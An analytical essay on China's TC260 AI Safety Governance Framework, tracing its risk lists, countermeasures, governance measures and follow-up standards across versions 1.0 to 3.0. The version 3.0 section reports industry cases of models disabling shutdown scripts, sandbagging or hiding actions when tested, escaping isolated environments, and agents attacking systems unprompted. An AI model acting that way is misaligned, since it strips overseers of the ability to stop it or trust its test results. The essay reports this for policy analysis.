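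In 2025, Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, warned against the belief that Chinese and Western views on safety were converging, and named Sheehan in doing so. Colville's evidence comes from rules for AI services rather than from the Framework. Standards that the CAC released in March 2025 require developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and update them monthly. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to these standards, so Colville concluded that the pledge also put political security first.

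Colville also asked Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek offered none and praised the government's work instead. This is good evidence of political control over chatbots, but it does not show whether Chinese officials also worry about biological weapons or runaway AI.

The two arguments are less opposed than they appear, because Sheehan wrote about a growing concern and Colville about the one that already determined what companies had to do. The Framework supports both, since TC260 included political content and uncontrollable AI in the same list. But Colville has the stronger case on priorities. A company must meet the CAC's content standards before it can legally launch a model, whereas the Framework's only technical measure against uncontrollable AI is a non-binding sentence about emergency controls.

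In a November 2025 report, CAICT gave self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) a "medium-low" priority, according to AI Safety in China. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium. CAICT scored risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It considered loss of control extremely severe but unlikely in the near term and dependent on immature technology, though it still recommended long-term monitoring and preparation. This method arguably counts much the same consideration twice, because a technology's immaturity is a main reason to think it is unlikely to cause harm soon.

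CAICT reports to a different ministry from TC260, so its ranking is not evidence of TC260's priorities. Some Chinese experts wanted much stronger measures. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that the central government should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. Experts at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, also called for international emergency procedures that could halt risky experiments. Yet the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts rather than top leaders were driving the discussion.

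### Shut-off mechanisms in version 2.0

By then, TC260 had strengthened its own position in version 2.0, adding a principle that refers to risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity" and requires AI to remain under human control at all times. An appendix adds that people should make the final decision at critical stages. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker would presumably cut a system off automatically when it crossed a set limit, and one-click control would let a person stop it immediately.

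According to the passages in the Tsinghua CISS glossary, version 2.0 also requires developers to test regularly for potential loss of control. This fills the most obvious gap in version 1.0.

TC260 later explained the danger from weapons more fully than in version 1.0. It said that training data contains basic theory relevant to weapons, and that extremists could combine a model's knowledge with retrieval, in which the model looks up documents while answering. Version 1.0 had already proposed excluding sensitive data from training. Retrieval makes this remedy less effective, because a model can look up material that its developer excluded.

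Version 1.0 already listed both weapons and uncontrollable AI among its risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, gave it too little credit in writing that version 2.0 brought existential risks into policy considerations. Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0, but that version advanced mainly in its response to those risks.

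### Reported cases in version 3.0

In version 3.0, TC260 classified unexpected AI behaviour as an inherent risk of models (2.1.1(d)). To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or bypass its safeguards. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

TC260 cites industry reports, without naming models or companies, that some models changed or disabled a shutdown script and so kept working after they were told to shut down. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models trying to raise their test scores escaped an isolated environment and entered real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder for people to control and interrupt AI, and to trust safety test results.

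The first of these cases suggests that the shut-off mechanisms in version 2.0 could fail. One-click control works only if the model cannot alter the mechanism that the click triggers, so developers would need to put that mechanism beyond the model's reach. The cases also weaken CAICT's argument based on the risk's low likelihood. None of them amounts to AI seizing control from humanity, but TC260 now treats unauthorised acquisition of resources, the first element in the 2024 entry, as a defect in models. TC260 still lists AI's eventual escape from human control among the derivative risks.

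The preface also warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control. Xinhua reports that the data and technology centre of the CAC, the regulator whose content rules Colville criticised, helped to prepare the document. Still, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published the day after the release, reports that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

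Version 3.0 also makes misuse and loss of control harder to tell apart. Its cybersecurity group now includes agents that begin with a legitimate task, break the rules to complete it, and attack computer systems without anyone asking them to. TC260 notes that advanced models have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks on their own in research and testing. In version 1.0, a cyberattack always had a human attacker. In the new entry, the person who set the task may have wanted nothing illegal, but TC260 still classes the attack as a risk of application.

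## Countermeasures and guidelines for developers and users

To deal with the 26 risks, TC260 sets out 21 technical countermeasures, ten governance measures and 35 guidelines for particular audiences. The technical countermeasures are steps for those who build, run or use AI systems. The governance measures are mostly tasks for the authorities, such as writing rules.

The Framework's closing table lists technical countermeasures for each risk and governance measures for whole groups of risks. The row on adversarial attacks, for instance, refers to secure development standards (4.1.1(b)). All six risks from models and algorithms share two governance measures, on explainability research and responsible development. The table does not include the guidelines for developers and users.

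The table lists the same five governance measures for all 13 application risks, which makes that half of the table much less useful. A company concerned about filter bubbles finds the same measures as one concerned about biological weapons, including AI system grading and international cooperation.

### Technical countermeasures

The framework lists only two countermeasures for risks from models and algorithms. The first is to keep improving explainability, so that people can understand a system's structure, reasoning and output. The second is to follow secure development standards from design to maintenance and remove as many security flaws and discriminatory tendencies as possible. TC260 relies on the second alone for bias, poor robustness, theft and adversarial attacks, which each need quite different work. A company might reduce bias by comparing a model's error rates across groups of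 people, but to prevent theft it has to control who can access the model's parameters.

The six countermeasures for data are more specific. Developers should respect people's rights over their personal information from collection to deletion, avoid infringing intellectual property, and choose accurate and varied data from legitimate sources. They should also protect sensitive data and leave out data on weapons. The table pairs the countermeasure on exports and cross-border data with the risk of improper or poisoned training data, which it would do little to prevent.

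TC260 wants companies to disclose how their AI systems work, what the risks are, and which outputs come from AI. It also wants them to protect platforms that host several models, keep computing services running, and check the security of their chips, software and data sources.

The nine countermeasures on the application side follow the four groups of risks:

- **Cyberspace:** protect running models from tampering, and make sure that systems handle sensitive data lawfully in their output.
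- **Real world:** limit services to what users need, and trace end uses.
- **Cognitive:** detect false or unexpected output, prevent abusive profiling of users' preferences and "personal mindset", and develop better tools for recognising AI-generated content.
- **Ethical:** check training data and output for discrimination, and equip AI in key sectors with emergency controls.

Some countermeasures in the table would fit other risks better. The table lists labelling of output as a countermeasure to software defects and backdoors, where a label would hardly help. It lists protection from tampering for the risk that people mistake AI content for human work. Labelling still covers the risk of mistaken authorship, because it is also one of the five governance measures for applications.

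### The ten governance measures

The first governance measure (5.1) could affect powerful AI the most. TC260 proposes that the authorities grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and test them according to their level of risk. It would also have the authorities register systems used in particular industries, and any system whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. Registered systems would need safety protection from design through maintenance.

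The capability threshold for registration could cover a powerful general-purpose model before its uses are known, while the industry criterion could cover a simple system that controls part of a power grid. TC260 gives no number for the threshold and does not explain how to measure either capacity. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

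The second measure (5.2) would use digital certificates to identify AI systems that serve the public. It also calls for new rules requiring AI output to carry explicit labels that people can notice, such as a caption on an image, and implicit labels hidden in the file for software to read. TC260 wants the rules to cover where content was created and how it spread, so that a viewer could still learn the origin of a video after several people had reposted it. The labels would do more to prevent honest confusion than deliberate deception, since a propagandist can crop out a caption or strip the hidden data.

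The seventh measure (5.7) calls for a system through which developers and service providers report and share information about risks and threats. The authorities would also track vulnerabilities and safety incidents, write emergency plans and hold drills. Sharing is particularly valuable when many products depend on one foundation model, because a fault that one company finds may affect all of them. However, the framework does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The table lists this measure only for risks from AI systems, such as backdoors and supply cuts, although its wording covers incidents in AI products and services generally.

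The other seven measures are broader:

- **5.3:** clearer rules on data security and personal information in AI training, labelling, use and output.
- **5.4:** ethical review standards, copyright rules suited to AI, and high-quality datasets.
- **5.5:** a more diverse and secure supply chain.
- **5.6:** research on explainability and on how AI can correct its errors.
- **5.8:** training for AI safety specialists, including in self-driving and healthcare.
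- **5.9:** public education, industry codes stricter than the regulations, and a channel for public complaints.
- **5.10:** international cooperation.

In version 3.0, TC260 regrouped its governance measures under five headings. One of them has no counterpart among the original ten. It covers regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials where companies can test new products under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes.

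### Guidelines for four audiences

The guidelines for developers are the most technical. TC260 asks developers to test models regularly for safety and security, with defined objectives and varied test data, using manual and automated methods. It then asks them to write detailed reports that analyse any problems and propose improvements. The guidelines do not require developers to publish these reports or send them to a regulator.

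Under the framework, developers should also assess bias and develop "alignment algorithms", methods for making a model's behaviour match intended values. One common method is to train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Commercial products should be able to return to an earlier version, which is useful when an update introduces a fault that the tests missed.

TC260 asks service providers to tell users what a product can do, how accurate it is and what they must not use it for. Providers should monitor risks in real time and keep a minimum level of service running during faults or attacks. They should also review developers' statements of responsibility, so that they can trace responsibility back to any "recursively employed AI models", presumably models built into other models. They should promptly report any safety incidents or vulnerabilities they find to the authorities.

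Users in key areas should keep AI under human control and be ready to work without it. They should assess a system's long-term effects before adopting it and audit it regularly. They should also record cases in which staff reject the AI's decision and study these disagreements, which could reveal errors in the AI or staff who override it too readily.

The framework gives general users only six guidelines, mostly ordinary consumer advice such as choosing reputable providers, reading the terms of service, not entering sensitive information unnecessarily, and protecting minors from excessive use. Many people probably will not read the terms carefully before they try a chatbot.

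### Example: a hospital's diagnostic model

Suppose one company develops a foundation model, a second fine-tunes it on chest scans and sells it as a diagnostic service, and a hospital uses the service to look for tumours. The table below lists some of the risks and the measures the Framework pairs with them.

| Risk in the hospital | Technical countermeasures | Governance measures |
|---|---|---|
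| Doctors cannot tell why the model flagged a scan (3.1.1(a)) | Improve explainability (4.1.1(a)) | Explainability research; responsible development |
| The model works less well for some ethnic groups (3.1.1(b)) | Secure development standards (4.1.1(b)) | Same two |
| Annotators mislabelled scans in the training data (3.1.2(c)) | Use accurate and varied data (4.1.2(e)) | Rules on data security and personal information |
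| Patients' records leak (3.1.2(d)) | Exclude weapons data; secure sensitive data (4.1.2(c), (d)) | Same |
| The foundation model passes on a security flaw (3.2.1(e)) | Prevent tampering; safeguard sensitive output (4.2.1(a), (b)) | Grading; traceability; specialist training; education and oversight; international cooperation |
| A wrong result or an outage harms a patient (3.2.2(a)) | Trace end uses to prevent weapons-making (4.2.2(b)) | Same five |

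The first three rows are reasonable but general. The measures against inherited flaws protect a model while it is running, but this flaw existed before the second company started work. Testing the foundation model before building on it would be more useful.

The last row is the most serious problem because it covers the harm that matters most in a hospital. A manager who looked up this risk in the Framework's table would find only advice to prevent people from using the tumour detector to build weapons. Emergency controls would help here, as they would with self-driving cars, but the table lists them elsewhere. The row's governance measures also omit incident reporting and emergency response.

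The guidelines are considerably better. The first company should test its model and warn others about conditions in which it becomes unreliable. The second is both a developer and a service provider, so both sets of guidelines apply to it. It should test the fine-tuned model, keep an earlier version available, trace responsibility to the first company's model, and explain the service's accuracy and limits to the hospital. The hospital, as a user in a key area, should assess and audit the service, keep it under human control, and make sure radiologists can work without it.

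If an update made the model miss tumours, the hospital's records of rejected results might reveal the problem. The hospital could then go back to using radiologists alone while the second company restored the earlier version and reported the incident to the authorities. This would work fairly well, but only if the second company knew about the problem. TC260 does not ask the hospital to report it to anyone. Nor does it ask the second company to tell the first, whose model other hospitals may also rely on. The information-sharing system in 5.7 could spread the warning once the authorities had built it. Patients are not one of the four audiences, and the public complaints channel in 5.9 may be their only way to raise a concern under the Framework.

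The second company's double role also shows a drawback of sorting the guidelines by audience. TC260 dropped this arrangement in version 2.0. SESEC reports that TC260 reorganized the guidelines around the life cycle of an AI system to leave fewer gaps. Version 3.0 has separate guidelines for developing models, deploying applications, operating them and using them. A hospital that fine-tuned its own model could follow all four in order.

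### Missing thresholds, deadlines and penalties

The Framework asks developers to test their models regularly, but it leaves them to decide how often and sets no score that a model must reach. A company could test a model once a year, write a report on its poor results, propose improvements and launch it anyway without clearly departing from the guidelines.

One defence of the Framework is that it was a plan, and exact requirements belonged in later standards. The text supports this for the governance measures, where TC260 says "we should formulate and introduce standards" on labelling. In 2024, SESEC also expected new Chinese standards to largely follow the Framework's basic elements. Another defence is that a precise threshold might have quickly become outdated.

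Calling the Framework a plan is a weaker defence of the guidelines, because they are instructions for companies to follow now. TC260 also does not say which body should carry out each governance measure or by when, which is an important omission even in a plan.

The absence of penalties is easier to defend, because legislators and regulators create penalties, and some already applied to the hospital example. Mishandling personal information can lead to fines of up to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, according to China Briefing, a news service for foreign investors. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar, gave companies another reason to comply in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about version 3.0. Wen said companies that follow the guidance voluntarily will gain more trust from consumers. But consumers need to know which companies follow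 it, and that is difficult when developers need not publish their test reports.

Voluntary guidance has not made thorough testing routine. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that regular professional testing was still urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards.

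### Standards that followed

In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan of standards, the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which was open for comment until 21 February and had no legal force of its own. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* reports that an annex matched standards to the Framework's three types of inherent risk and four types of application risk. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) adds that the plan included standards for security management, key technologies, and testing and evaluation.

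The Framework shaped how TC260 organised this plan, but much of the content was older. SESEC counted 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three implementation guidelines that TC260 had already published. Eight more documents were in progress, only one of them a mandatory standard.

Four standards on generative AI were already out for public comment when TC260 released the Framework, according to SESEC. They covered the safety of services, data annotation, training data and the labelling of AI content. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, lists four generative AI standards that took effect in 2025, apparently the same ones. The Framework cannot have prompted these standards, since the drafts came first, but it may have influenced their final wording.

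The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is the only mandatory one of the four. It took effect on 1 September 2025, alongside binding labelling rules from the CAC and other government bodies. Together they implement much of measure 5.2.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets numerical thresholds of the kind the Framework's guidelines lack. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as a recommended standard, in effect since 1 November 2025. Under the standard, service providers must not collect data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of the 31 risks the standard lists. TC260 had published a technical document on the subject in February 2024 and a draft standard that May, months before the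 Framework.

The standard is only recommended, but companies have reason to follow it because it supports the official filing and testing of AI services. Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted whether the authorities could enforce its stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

### Risk grading and sector rules

Grading is more closely tied to the Framework. Measure 5.1 proposed it in general terms, and TC260 developed it in version 2.0 with five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. Sheehan and Singer report that the level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. Ten days after releasing that version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard.

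TC260 released that draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, the draft grades applications by how likely a risk is and how severe its effects would be, and uses the strictest applicable result as the overall level. The hospital's service would presumably receive a higher risk level than a system that recommends films. Such national standards are usually recommended rather than mandatory, though regulators often use them to judge whether a company complies with binding laws.

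China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, and Digital Policy Alert lists the draft as still in consultation. China Briefing calls the 14-month period unusually long. The year may be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 would have allowed exactly 60 days, a common consultation period for Chinese standards.

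TC260 is also preparing more specific guidance for hospitals. A centre under the National Health Commission helped write TC260's draft guide to the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), published in January. In July 2026, TC260 called for participants to draft separate documents for healthcare, finance and broadcasting. It also issued guidelines on AI ethics in May, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a reference document. These ethics guidelines continue the work that measure 5.4 proposed, but do not bind companies.

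Transport is further ahead. Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) reports that a mandatory safety standard for automated driving had reached its final draft in June 2026, with a proposed start date of 1 July 2027. The industry ministry announced the standard, and there is no sign that the Framework prompted it. Still, the standard should protect passengers far more than the Framework's advice on tracing end uses.

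### The registration threshold

Chinese regulators do not appear to have set the capability threshold that TC260 proposed in section 5.1. China's filing system for AI had more than 700 generative models on its register by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, but the system began before the Framework and uses a different test.

Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains that providers must file a generative AI service if it can influence public opinion or mobilise society. A company that uses another firm's filed model to offer such a service to the public goes through a separate registration. The guide's criteria do not include computing power or reasoning ability. A company may therefore have to file a fairly weak public chatbot but not a much more capable model that it uses only internally.

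The draft grading standard could eventually change this because it takes an AI system's capability and autonomy into account. China Briefing suggests that stricter filing or licensing requirements for high-risk applications might follow, but the draft does not introduce them.
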